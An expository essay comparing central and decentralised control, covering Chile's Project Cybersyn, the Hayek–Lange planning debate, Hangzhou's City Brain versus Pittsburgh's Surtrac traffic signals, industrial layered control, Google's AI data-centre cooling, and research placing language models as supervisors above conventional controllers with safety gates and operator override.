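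The warning rule seems to have suffered most. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office received the firms' figures every afternoon, ran them through the mainframe and sent the results to CORFO without first notifying the interventors. The equipment was the same, but the factories lost the head start on which Beer's argument for their autonomy rested. When a delay protects local control, skipping it can turn the system into ordinary central monitoring, and the people in the factories may not find out.

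Cybernet proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners began a national strike that threatened to bring down the government. Flores set up a command centre with 20 telex machines, and officials extended the network beyond industry to reach the whole length of the country. They received about 2,000 messages a day about which roads were open, where the trucks were and who was short of fuel or materials. According to CORFO's energy secretary, Gustavo Silva, the network let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 drivers on strike.

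Medina credits the network with helping the government survive. How much it helped is hard to judge, because Silva and Flores were members of the government they were describing, and because Allende brought three senior officers into his cabinet when the strike ended, which may also have helped. The role of the telex machines is clearer. They carried messages quickly between people, who decided where to send the trucks, and this didn't require the forecasting program, the simulator or the room.

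After the strike, officials used the network to produce a daily report on production, transport and shortages. Its figures were several days old, whereas earlier statistics had taken six months to collect. When a second truck strike began in August 1973, officials again used the telexes to find vehicles and passable roads, but this couldn't protect the drivers, and by the middle of the month 20 people had died.

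Flores came to think that the system was useful but couldn't overcome inflation, the lack of foreign credit or the danger of a coup. Cybersyn measured flows of materials and goods, but more and more of the trouble came from other sources. Beer, by contrast, wanted to extend his methods to distribution, consumption and government itself. He later admitted that his model couldn't represent the changes in economic management under Allende.

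The factories were slow to adopt the wider plan too. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile plants for the project, told Beer in 1973 that he had not met one manager who was really motivated by its central idea. They accepted the tools as a way to manage more effectively along traditional lines. Beer had wanted workers to help build the models, but engineers often talked only to management, and most workers never heard of the system. At one appliance maker, where the interventor supported the project, employees used its figures to work out bonuses, but the factory dropped it when he left.

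### Hayek, Lange and the planner's two problems

Economists had been arguing for 50 years about whether anybody could run an economy from the centre. Ludwig von Mises began the dispute in 1920. He argued that without private owners, machines and materials would have no real market prices, so planners would have no way to compare one production plan with another. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error, much as the price-setter did for the bakery's ovens.

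Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that the main difficulty in planning an economy is gathering the necessary knowledge. To calculate the best use of resources, a planner has to know what the resources are, what people want and what each factory could do differently, and nobody has all that knowledge in one place. His examples include the shipper who knows of half-empty journeys and the trader who knows of surplus stock that could fill a gap. Much of this knowledge stays true for only a day or two, and some of it is skill that its owner couldn't write down.

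In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange returned to the argument and proposed putting the equations on an electronic computer, which he said would solve them in less than a second. He saw the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, slow and prone to swings that harm people. He conceded that some economies might have more goods and more complicated equations than any computer could handle, and that where shops already sold consumer goods, actual sales would have to confirm the computer's forecasts.

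A very small plan shows how much this leaves out. Input-output equations, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed, add up what industries need from one another and what final customers want. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, a tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of steel in mining equipment, and customers want 90 tonnes of steel and no coal:

- steel = 0.2 × coal + 90
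- coal = 0.5 × steel

The answer is 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. Suppose the steelworks' manager, worried about running short, reports that each tonne of steel takes a full tonne of coal. The computer solves the new equations just as fast, and the answer becomes 112.5 tonnes of each. The plan now calls for more than twice as much coal, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

A planner therefore has a computing problem and an information problem. Lange's computer deals with the first. Solving the second requires reports that are truthful, reach the centre while they are still current, and include what people know but have never put into words. Cybersyn's telexes made reports much more current, but they did not make an interventor honest about his factory. Five variables also leave out most of what an experienced foreman knows.

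A simulation shows how easily the two problems are confused. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compared a computer planner with two kinds of simulated market in artificial economies of 150 sectors. He scored each by a combined loss that included unmet demand, inequality and pollution. In the first ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for one with extra trading. But the planner was given the table of what every sector needs from every other, which is a large part of the knowledge Hayek said nobody could have. The markets were also at a disadvantage because, in a typical economy, about 41% of the sectors had no firm. Fernández Salguero warns that the results don't establish that planning works better.

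### How far better AI would help the planner

Better AI eases the computing problem most, and its effect on the information problem is disputed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that it eases both, because it can turn a skilled worker's habits into data that headquarters can copy, and it can take in far more of those data than human managers could.

They put the argument into a model of a headquarters and N local managers. Headquarters can process K of the N managers' assets. When it directs assets together, each manager's investment becomes λ times as productive as when headquarters handles that manager's asset alone. The last quantity, α, is the share of an investment's value that a manager could get without headquarters. If local knowledge can be transferred, and the managers are all alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

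λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 managers and an α of 0.2, central control is worthwhile only if λ is above about 2.4 when headquarters can process half of the assets, or above about 1.2 when it can process all of them. AI that raises this capacity, K, therefore makes central control worthwhile for much smaller gains from coordination.

Their example from the 1980s is Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose head office used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and give away samples. This is good evidence that software can take over local decisions, but all the shops sold biscuits. The model has the same limit. It assumes that coordinating an asset brings the same gain whichever other assets are involved, so it treats two biscuit shops the same as a biscuit shop and a copper mine. It therefore can't be used to decide whether one supervisor should cover different industries.

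Knowledge can also move from the centre to local managers. Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a restaurant owner with good AI could do the forecasting and stock planning that once required a large company's head office, and so might not need one.

*The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) goes further in arguing against central planning. It argues that AI can collect facts that already exist, but some knowledge comes into being only when people act, for instance when a buyer facing a real price decides what to give up. A planner can't gather that knowledge in advance, however good the AI. Davidson adds that companies can plan internally only because outside markets supply prices.

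This argument is persuasive for new products and changing tastes, but much weaker for a furnace, where a sensor can record the temperature and the fuel burned whether or not anybody trades. Sensors also make some false reports harder, but a manager can still exaggerate next year's needs or hide a better way of working, and can use AI to make the story more convincing. Of the three things a planner needs from reports, better AI and cheap sensors help most with keeping them up to date, partly with conveying unspoken skill, and least with truthfulness when the person reporting has something to gain.

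### Supervision across industries

Cybersyn didn't test Lange's idea, because it never calculated a plan for the economy. Its design was even partly consistent with Hayek's view, since it left ordinary decisions to the people on the spot and referred upward only the problems they had failed to solve. A government that owns a hundred factories can reasonably want such a limited supervisor just to learn which ones are in trouble, even if the factories have little to do with one another.

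Active direction across industries proved useful when they all ran short of the same thing. In ordinary weeks a textile mill and a food plant could each find their own transport. During the strike they competed for the same trucks, and somebody with a view of the whole country could decide which needed them more. Because the strike created this competition, the case supports a central team for a shared emergency much better than it supports permanent control.

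The coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project 22 months after Beer's first visit. Nobody had yet learned whether the recovery times were right, whether interventors would start managing their five figures instead of their factories, or whether officials would interfere in a factory once they could see its figures every day. Beer had worried about such interference. He warned that people who took the tools without the rest of the design could use them for oppression, and in 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa both invited him to build similar systems. Chile's new military rulers tried to understand the system, failed, and dismantled the operations room.

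## Traffic signals: Hangzhou's central platform and Pittsburgh's signals that coordinate with each other

City Brain, a computing platform in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou, uses live video from thousands of road cameras to time traffic signals across the city. The factories in Project Cybersyn, by contrast, could report to Santiago only once a day. Surtrac, built by researchers in Pittsburgh, times signals without a central platform. A small computer at each junction works out the timing there and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way. Both systems must handle the tight coupling between signals on busy streets.

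### How camera data reach Hangzhou's signals

Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business, proposed City Brain in 2016. *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hangzhou had 2.6 million cars in 2016, more per resident than any other provincial capital in China. A pilot began in Xiaoshan district that September, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba Cloud to use artificial intelligence to smooth Hangzhou traffic flow*.

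Reports by the news site Shine and by CNN Business, together with the company's own product page, Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain*, describe how the data reach the lights:

1. Cameras film the junctions. Image-recognition software counts the cars and records whether they go straight on, turn left or turn right.
2. The platform adds location data, such as the GPS positions of cars and buses and information from the map service AutoNavi. A camera counts everything that passes one spot, while location data follow some of the vehicles along a whole road.
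3. Software combines the two to find out where traffic is building up and why, and calculates how long each light should stay green.
4. The platform adjusts the lights. In its launch announcement, Alibaba Cloud gave the example of a green light that lasts longer when a vehicle changes direction.

The platform directly controls less than the name "City Brain" suggests. It times traffic signals and can keep a series of them green for an ambulance. It also detects accidents, but people still deal with them. By the launch of version 2.0, more than 200 traffic officers were receiving its alerts on their phones, according to Alizila's *Alibaba Cloud Launched 'ET City Brain 2.0' in Hangzhou* (2018). Alibaba says the detections are more than 92% accurate, so up to one in 12 could be wrong. The platform gives firefighters information such as water pressure and the positions of hydrants and gas pipes.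 Alibaba Cloud also describes the platform adjusting bus frequencies and dispatching taxis, and Shine reported at the launch that it could rearrange lanes or ban turns. It is unclear how much of this the platform does without a person's approval.

A central platform is well suited to clearing a route for an ambulance, because one decision has to override the signals at many junctions at once. *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (Li, 2018) describes a field test in which an ambulance drove seven kilometres through 21 traffic lights in about 14 minutes instead of nearly half an hour. The result comes from a single staged run and leaves out the delay to drivers held at red lights on the side roads.

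### From 128 junctions to a shared data system

In an early phase, City Brain controlled the lights at 128 junctions. By September 2018 it covered 420 square kilometres and, by Alizila's count, more than 1,300 traffic lights. Xinhua reported 4,500 connected cameras.

City Brain was also spreading beyond traffic. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou to unlock door for smart traffic management* reports that in 2018 the city said the project would draw on data from 26 urban management systems. Two years later the platform was helping the city respond to the coronavirus, according to Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020). It supplied computing power and shared data for the health code, a phone pass, and for a website that paid public aid to businesses. More than 17 million people had obtained the pass by that April, and the website had paid out over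 700 million yuan, according to Chongqing Daily's *杭州城市大脑 赋予一座城市思考的能力* (2020), which also counted nearly 6,000 software interfaces to the central system. Later in 2020 the city passed an ordinance on City Brain that required departments to share data with each other, which had been optional. The platform now integrates data from more than 50 departments.

Hangzhou's City Brain is closer to a shared store of data and computing power, with many separate applications on top, than to one AI in charge of everything. Wang and colleagues describe a city as a living organism that needs a brain to coordinate it, which makes the system sound more centralised than it is. The health code didn't need data on how long a light stayed green, nor did the signals need records of which firms had received aid. City Brain spread because a new service could reuse data and machines that the city already had, which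 can happen even when the services don't depend on each other. Central direction across services matters in the few places where they interact, as when an ambulance needs green lights.

### What rose by 15.3%

City Brain's best-known result, 15.3%, is cited both as a rise in speed and as a cut in travel time. The two aren't equivalent, because travel time over a fixed distance is the distance divided by the speed. Cars that go 15.3% faster take 1/1.153 of the original time, a saving of 13.3%. To save 15.3% of the time, they would have to go 18.1% faster.

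The evidence better supports reading the percentage as a rise in speed than as a cut in travel time. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reported that the average speed of cars had risen by 15.3% on the roads with the 128 junctions. Alibaba Cloud also reports a 15% rise in speed on roads with automated signals in Xiaoshan, and separately lists a three-minute saving in travel time. That increase in speed would save three minutes on a journey of about 23 minutes. Kazinform added that travel time on bridges was "similarly reduced", which may be why the percentage has been applied to travel time. However, the 128 junctions and the Xiaoshan roads may not have belonged to the same pilot.

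The Xiaoshan result comes from Alibaba, which built the system and sells it to other cities. Kazinform did not say who measured the 15.3%. Neither account gives the dates and hours of the measurements or the change in speed on similar roads outside the pilot. The improvement may be real, but a reader can't tell how much of it the signals caused.

### Hangzhou's congestion ranking

Alibaba also credits City Brain with Hangzhou's fall from fifth to 57th place among China's most congested cities, a change it announced at the 2018 launch. Some drivers agreed that traffic had improved. One, a driver for the ride-hailing company Didi, told CNN Business that driving three kilometres had once taken him 40 minutes.

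A city's drop in a congestion ranking is weak evidence that its signal system works, because the city can also drop when traffic gets worse elsewhere. To credit City Brain, Alibaba would have to show that traffic improved more on the roads City Brain controlled than on comparable roads it didn't, and the announcement contained no such comparison.

The longer record is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that the number of cars rose by 65% over nearly a decade while the congestion index stayed about the same. UN-Habitat, a United Nations agency, published their report, but its principal author, Wang Jian, is partly describing his own invention. Over the same period, the metro grew from 104 kilometres in early 2018 to 516 kilometres, according to Zhejiang Provincial Department of Transport's *杭州打造人民满意城市交通实践范例* (2024), and the expressway network passed 500 kilometres. Most of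 the new metro lines opened too late to explain the 2018 ranking, but they could explain much of what happened afterwards.

When Hangzhou had about three million cars, City Brain's data showed that only about 300,000 were on the road at peak times. Wang and colleagues conclude that a city should count moving cars rather than registered ones. By the same argument, a 65% rise in registered cars doesn't show how much traffic the signals had to handle.

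### One planning cycle at a Pittsburgh junction

Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), in *SURTRAC*, describe the system they developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The computer in the roadside cabinet at each junction can repeat the following cycle as often as once a second:

1. Cameras detect passing cars at the stop line, at the exits and further back along each approach.
2. The software groups cars that are queuing or travelling together into clusters, so that it has to plan for a few clusters instead of dozens of cars.
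3. It treats the junction as a machine and each cluster as a job, and looks for the order of jobs that causes the least total delay. If two partial plans have served the same clusters and end with the same one, it keeps only the plan with less delay. This makes the search fast enough to look 120 seconds ahead.
4. The first part of the plan goes to the signal controller, which extends the current green or ends it.
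5. From the plan and recent turning patterns, the computer estimates how many cars will leave by each road and when. It sends these expected outflows to the junctions next along those roads.
6. Those junctions add the expected cars to the ones their own cameras can see, and plan again.

Suppose the main road has a green light, two cars are waiting on a side street, and changing the lights takes 5 seconds. A message from a neighbouring junction shows that ten cars will arrive on the main road in 4 seconds and need 20 seconds to pass. Without that message, the junction would switch at once, and the two cars would wait 5 seconds each. If it then served the side street for 4 seconds and switched back, the main road would be green again after 14 seconds. The ten cars would have waited 10 seconds each, bringing the total delay to 110 car-seconds. With the message, the junction keeps the main road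 green until the ten cars have passed, and the two cars wait 29 seconds each, for a total of 58 car-seconds. The message nearly halves the delay, and the junction chooses between the two plans without a supervisor.

A junction's expected outflow depends partly on data from neighbouring junctions, so information about a large group of cars also reaches junctions more than one street ahead of them.

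The method assumes that neighbouring junctions will keep to their plans, but sometimes they don't. Two junctions close together can keep changing their plans in response to each other, much as the bakery's power price kept overshooting when its adjustments were too large. A short road can also fill up and block the junction behind it. The designers added one mechanism to damp the oscillation and another to change the lights early when a road is about to fill. Both are fixed rules, and people had to foresee the problems to write them.

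### The nine-junction pilot

The researchers installed Surtrac at nine junctions in East Liberty, a Pittsburgh neighbourhood where redevelopment had changed the traffic. Three major roads cross there in a triangle, and the junctions are only 116 metres apart on average. The busiest direction shifts during the day, so the signals can't always favour one main road.

During rush hours, eight of the junctions had run on coordinated timing plans that engineers had optimised by computer and installed in early 2011. At other times, each had responded to its own detectors. The ninth had used one fixed plan with no coordination. To measure the difference, drivers drove the 12 busiest routes while a phone recorded their position. They made three full runs in each of four periods of the day in March 2012, under the old system, and again in June, under Surtrac. In both months they also made one extra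 run on a Friday afternoon, when traffic was especially heavy.

| Period | Cut in travel time | Cut in waiting time | Cut in number of stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | 30% | 48% | 29% |
| Midday | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Afternoon rush | 23% | 36% | 9% |
| Evening | 18% | 28% | 35% |
| Overall, weighted by traffic | 26% | 41% | 31% |

Traffic was about 5% heavier in June, so lighter traffic doesn't explain the gains. Despite the average gains, four of the 12 routes got worse on at least one measure in each period except midday, when only one did. The researchers attribute the large midday gain partly to the old system's difficulty handling that much traffic. Three runs per period is also a small sample. The reported 21% cut in emissions was estimated with a fuel-consumption model, not measured from exhaust.

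A larger limitation of the pilot is that it did not compare Surtrac with a modern central system on the same streets, so it cannot show whether a supervisor works better than separate systems. It also did not test Surtrac with the messages between signals switched off. Surtrac responded to traffic second by second and the old rush-hour plans did not, so the 26% improvement combines the benefit of quick response with the benefit of coordination between neighbouring signals. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that more centralised systems have worked well in many places, particularly along roads where traffic in one direction dominates.

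### Why the two sets of results can't be ranked

City Brain became permanent city infrastructure, with its own ordinance and, by 2025, more than ten AI agents for jobs such as public services. Surtrac, a more modest project, ran continuously from June 2012, and when the pilot paper came out the researchers were adding nine more junctions and preparing to hand the system over to the city. These histories don't show which design controls traffic better, because City Brain had much wider aims and the backing of Alibaba and the city government.

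Two newer Chinese deployments show more clearly why results are hard to compare. In January 2026, Shanghai police reported that an AI model at 360 junctions had raised average speed by 12.9% (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle*, 2026). ITU's *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)* gives figures for both speed and travel time in Tongzhou, a district of Beijing. The fourth column below converts each rise in speed into the time it would save on a fixed route.

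| Place | Junctions | Reported rise in speed | Time saving this implies | Reported time saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | 128 | 15.3% | 13.3% | – |
| Shanghai | 360 | 12.9% | 11.4% | – |
| Tongzhou | – | 15.6% | 13.5% | 32.5% |
| Pittsburgh | 9 | 34.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |

Pittsburgh's two figures agree closely but Tongzhou's don't, probably because they cover different roads or average the journeys differently. Speeds rose almost equally in Tongzhou and Hangzhou, so comparing Tongzhou's 32.5% with Hangzhou's 15.3% would wrongly suggest that one system was twice as good.

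Surtrac's 34% is the gain over the timing plans that happened to be in place at nine junctions in a changing neighbourhood, so it is not directly comparable with the much lower Chinese figures. A system that replaces poor timings will show a large gain even if it is mediocre. The people who built or run each system also reported its results. A fair test would alternate a central system and Surtrac on the same streets, week by week, with the same cameras and drivers.

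Tongzhou's engineers built a system that switches between the two designs as traffic changes. Off-peak, each signal adapts on its own. As traffic grows, the system coordinates the signals along a road to produce a "green wave", and at peak hours it coordinates a whole area and diverts cars around the edge. The level of coordination matches how much junctions affect each other, which is a little on empty roads and a lot on full ones. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, notes that the system still has trouble with incomplete data and exceptional conditions.

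### A language model above the signal controller

Researchers have begun to try language models as supervisors for those exceptional conditions. In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) give a language model the job of a police officer who has to go to a junction and take over the signals after a crash. The model changes a few numbers inside an ordinary controller, a form of layered control that is standard in industrial plants. They don't let it switch the lights itself because it responds too slowly, it can state falsehoods with confidence, and replacing a city's controllers would be expensive.

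One of the controllers they use is a "max-pressure" controller. For every direction that could get a green light, it takes the queue waiting to go, subtracts the queue on the road ahead, and multiplies the result by a weight for how many cars the lane can carry. The direction with the highest total gets the green. This rule can fail when a crash blocks a lane. Suppose 20 cars are stuck behind a wreck, 12 cars are free to move in the other direction, and the roads ahead are empty. With both weights at 1, the controller compares 20 with 12 and gives the green to the stuck cars. Lowering the blocked lane's weight to 0.7 still gives it the higher total, 14. A weight of 0.5 gives it 10, so the other direction gets the green, but only until the stuck queue passes 24. Only a weight of zero keeps the green from going to the blocked lane however long its queue grows.

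In one of the paper's examples, with road maintenance closing a lane, the language model chose 0.7 for it when it received only basic instructions and 0.5 when the researchers also told it to reason step by step. It chose zero after they gave it a small database of past incidents. The full system works as follows:

1. It receives the time, place and type of the incident.
2. It looks up past incidents with a similar description, then others that had a similar effect on traffic.
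3. The language model works out which lanes the incident affects and sets their weights.
4. A second language-model step checks the reasoning and stores the case, with its verdict, for next time.

All the tests simulated a single isolated junction in SUMO, a traffic simulator. On overloaded roads after a crash, the average delay under the max-pressure controller was 306 seconds. A language model without the database cut it to 263 seconds, and the full system cut it to 232. For a second type of controller, which predicts traffic a short way ahead and sets its timings accordingly, the full system cut the delay from 216 seconds to 185. The gains during road maintenance were smaller. On moderately busy roads with this predictive controller, a language model without the database raised the delay from 55 seconds to as much as 60.

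Two of the incidents, an ambulance and an elderly pedestrian who walks slowly, had no match in the database, and the system learned from its first attempt at each. With one of the language models, the share of elderly pedestrians who finished crossing on green rose from 84% at the first attempt to 99% at the second. But a supervisor for unforeseen incidents has to do well the first time, and at the first attempt roughly one in six of these pedestrians was still in the road when the light changed.

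The system also received a correct description of every incident, whereas a system in real traffic would depend on cameras or reports from drivers. Wei and colleagues compared it with unassisted controllers and with simpler uses of a language model, but not with a police officer or a fixed rule that sets the weight of any blocked lane to zero. Such a rule might achieve much of the same gain after a crash. The experiment covered only one junction, so it can't show whether a language model would help junctions coordinate.

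*LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. Its language model supervises eight slip roads onto an expressway in Changchun, China. Simple controllers regulate the flow on each slip road every minute, and every three minutes the model selects which of them should hold back more cars. In training, the researchers followed the effects of each decision beyond those three minutes, so that the model wouldn't learn to clear one queue by creating another. They report that it did better than separate controllers and than supervisors that followed fixed rules or learned without language. This too was a simulation, but they trained the model in a simpler simulator than the one they tested it in, so it is less likely to have merely learned one simulator's quirks.

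*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, an August 2026 review by Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, supports a limited role for language models in signal control. It classifies 42 groups of studies on AI agents in transport. Only one, on self-driving cars, includes a controlled test in the real world, and none covers sustained routine use. The review counts Virtual Traffic Police as simulation evidence. It finds a case for using language models to interpret incidents, suggest strategies and configure controllers within limits. Sabir and colleagues would leave timing, coordination, hard constraints, monitoring and fallback with verified controllers and accountable operators. For example, a language model could alert the controller to a blocked lane, but the controller would still set when the light turns green. The system simulated by He and colleagues already goes further,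 since its language model does some of the coordinating. Their simulations are a reason to test that in the field, but not yet to rely on it.

### What an operator can inspect and override

An operator in Hangzhou can see far more of the city than one in Pittsburgh. City Brain's "digital cockpit" displays conditions across Hangzhou, backed by camera video, so an operator can spot a jam that spans several districts. An operator who can see the traffic may still not know why the platform chose a particular timing. Alibaba's product page and launch reports don't explain how an operator would check or overrule a timing, and the ordinance's principle of "security controllability" doesn't settle how that would work in practice. City Brain also intrudes more on people's privacy. Alibaba advertises a search for individual vehicles by image, while Surtrac's detectors pass on only counts of cars and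 the time they occupy a spot.

In Surtrac, an engineer can examine one junction's clusters, its current plan and the messages from its neighbours. The old signal controller stays beneath the software and still enforces the minimum and maximum green times. It also keeps its previous settings, so the engineer can return one junction to them while the others continue under Surtrac. If a junction loses contact with a neighbour, it can work from recent data for up to about 20 seconds, and after that it estimates the missing traffic from what is passing its own stop line. A jam along a whole road is harder to diagnose because no computer holds a plan for the network, so the engineer has to piece together the cause from several junctions' plans. There is also no central place to change the system's priorities, such as the balance between cars and pedestrians, so somebody has to change the rule and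 install it at every junction.

Virtual Traffic Police leaves the most readable record: a description of the incident, the past cases it looked up, a written explanation and the new weights. An operator can quickly check the weights against traffic conditions on the street. The explanation is less reliable evidence, because a language model can write a convincing reason for a bad choice. The controller still applies its limits on green time, but the published design has no step for a person to approve the new weights. Sabir and colleagues recommend human approval where mistakes could do serious harm, and a separate safety monitor that can reject the model's instructions.

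The controller keeps the last weights it received until the language model changes them, so a failure of the model would be easy to miss. Those weights may no longer suit the conditions on the road, even though holding the last target is usually a safe response when a supervisor fails. If the model stops working after it has set the weight of a blocked approach to zero, the controller will keep giving no weight to the cars there after the wreck has been cleared. An operator would need an alarm for old weights, or a timer that restores the normal ones.

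## Industrial plants: supervisors that adjust specialised controllers

Factories, refineries and power stations had supervisors long before language models were used to supervise traffic signals. Their control systems are layered. In the lowest layer, each regulatory loop keeps one measurement at its target value, called the setpoint. A temperature controller, for example, reads a thermometer many times a minute, compares the reading with the setpoint and adjusts a steam valve. Most loops use a formula called PID (proportional-integral-derivative), which sets the valve according to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The controller needs no information about the rest of the plant.

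A slower supervisory layer chooses the setpoints. The best temperature for a reactor depends on things its own controller can't measure, such as the quality of the raw material, the price of steam and how much the next unit can take. An operator or an optimisation program weighs these every few minutes or hours. The control loops have usually settled by then, so a few readings describe the plant well enough, as one thermometer did for Simon's room once its temperature had evened out.

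Safety systems work independently of both layers. An interlock can keep a pump from starting while its outlet valve is shut. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors and can shut the plant down whatever the other controllers command. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) would keep any language model subordinate to these protections, because the model may invent component names, propose actions the plant can't carry out or ignore a valve's limits.

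### Two loops in one distillation column

A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it. Vapour rises through a stack of trays while liquid runs down, and the light component, which boils more easily, collects at the top. Operators control the column mainly through two flows, reflux and boilup. Reflux is condensed top product sent back down the column, and more of it makes the top product purer. Boilup is vapour from a heater at the bottom, and more of it drives the light component out of the bottom product. One controller could therefore adjust the reflux to hold the top purity, and another could adjust the boilup to hold the bottom purity.

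The two controllers interfere with each other because each flow affects both ends of the column. Suppose one more unit of reflux raises the light component's share by 36 points at both the top and the bottom, while one more unit of boilup lowers it by 35 points at the top and 36 at the bottom. To raise the share at the top by 36 points, the top controller adds a unit of reflux. This also raises the share at the bottom by 36 points, so the bottom controller adds a unit of boilup, which lowers the share at the top by 35 points. The top has gained only one point, so the top controller adds more reflux, and the bottom controller responds with more boilup. Both flows have to rise by 36 units for the top to gain the full 36 points.

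Control engineers measure this interaction by the relative gain, which is a flow's effect when the other loop is off divided by its effect when the other loop is working. Loops that don't affect each other have a relative gain of 1. In the example it is 36. It is roughly the same in Column A, a simulated 40-stage column from control engineer Sigurd Skogestad's work that researchers use as a standard test.

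One remedy is to give both flows to a single controller. Model predictive control (MPC) does this by planning:

1. It measures the state of the column and uses a mathematical model to forecast what different sequences of flow changes would do over a limited period ahead.
2. Among the sequences that keep the plant within its limits, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost, counting both the distance from the targets and the size of the changes.
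3. It makes only the first change.
4. It measures again and makes a new plan.

The plan may never break a hard limit, but it may break a soft one at a penalty. The MPC in *DataCenterGym* (2026), which describes a simulator for scheduling work in data centres, uses soft limits.

In the example, MPC would raise reflux and boilup together from the start, without waiting for one loop to upset the other. But it would rely on a small difference between two large effects. If a unit of boilup actually takes 34 points off the top instead of 35, each pair of changes gains two points instead of one, so a 3% error in one of the model's numbers doubles the result. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites evidence that simple rules outperform MPC once uncertainty about the model exceeds about 67%, and the threshold is probably much lower for a column like this one.

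When MPC adjusts the flows directly, it is a larger specialised controller, not a supervisor. In other plants it works a level higher, giving setpoints to PID loops. Either way, engineers can manage tight coupling inside a column without a general AI. They can also reduce the coupling, as Column A's loops would interact less if the column were controlled through other combinations of flows.

### Google's data centres: from advice to control

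Fans, pumps and chillers in a data centre also affect the same temperatures, and Google was early to put a learned supervisor over them. Its AI company DeepMind announced that machine learning had reduced the cooling bill by 40%. At that stage, which began in 2016, the system only made recommendations, and managers decided whether to follow them.

The operators learned from the advice, for instance, to spread the cooling load over more equipment instead of less. But carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether the system could do that too. In August 2018 Google announced that it had given the algorithm control of cooling at several data centres. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described this as the first autonomous industrial control system on such a scale. Branwen had predicted that advisory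 tools would turn into agents, and this one did so partly because the operators wanted it to.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that repeats the same cycle every five minutes. The system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would change energy use and temperature. The system discards any action whose effect is too uncertain, then picks the one that uses the least energy within its safety limits. The data centre's local control system checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

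The developers built in eight safeguards, including conventional rules that can take over smoothly and an automatic return to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit. Operators can leave AI control at any time. The developers also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings.

Google reported that energy used per unit of cooling had improved by 12% when direct control began and by about 30% nine months later. It compared the centres with their own past performance, and gave no figures in the announcement for similar centres that kept the old controls.

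*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that critics had already faulted the 40% claim because it hadn't been peer-reviewed and others couldn't reproduce it. The same paper credits Lazic and colleagues (2018) with a rigorously documented 17.9% cut in cooling costs at Google's data centres using model predictive control (MPC). *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller of this kind that learned a simple linear model of the building by making small random changes within safe bounds. A later learning system in a working data centre saved 14% to 21% of energy. These percentages have different baselines and don't all measure the same thing, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do suggest expecting savings closer to 20% than 40% until someone documents larger ones.

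### A language model that sets targets for a column

Neural networks like Google's need a long record of data from the plant they will run. A language model can start from written instructions, which makes it attractive for conditions that engineers haven't modelled well. Rosenthal (2026) tested a language model as the supervisor of Column A in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*. The July 2026 preprint is by one independent researcher, but it has strengths that many larger projects lack. Rosenthal fixed the success criteria before running the agent, repeated the runs with different random seeds, and reported the predictions that failed.

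The column was supposed to produce a top product with 99% of the light component and a bottom product with 1%. Rosenthal compared four arrangements: PID controllers alone, MPC alone, an agent that sets targets for the MPC, and the same agent with a gate that can block its targets. Each arrangement was scored by adding up the gap between actual and desired composition over time, so lower is better. A gap of 0.01 that lasts 30 minutes adds 0.3 to the score.

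The conventional controllers were strong baselines. Rosenthal chose the PID settings by comparing several tuning methods, and the best scored 0.836 over five scenarios at the normal operating point. MPC scored 0.122 on the same scenarios, but its linear model and fixed penalty on large flow changes were a known weakness. Rosenthal tried penalties from the original up to 1,000 times as strong, and none worked well both at the normal operating point and far from it. Rosenthal used a penalty 100 times the original when comparing MPC with the agent away from the normal operating point.

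The agent works in a five-minute cycle:

1. An "observer", which is ordinary code, collects the compositions, flows, feed conditions and error so far, and puts them into a prompt.
2. An "optimiser", the only part that uses a language model, returns a target for the top, a target for the bottom and a written reason. The main tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with openly available weights.
3. A "critic", also ordinary code, rejects targets that are physically impossible or in the wrong order, such as a top target below the bottom one. The optimiser can then revise its answer up to twice.
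4. If it still fails, the system repeats the last accepted targets, or stops the run if there are none.
5. A limiter spreads large changes over time, and the MPC moves the flows to reach the new targets.

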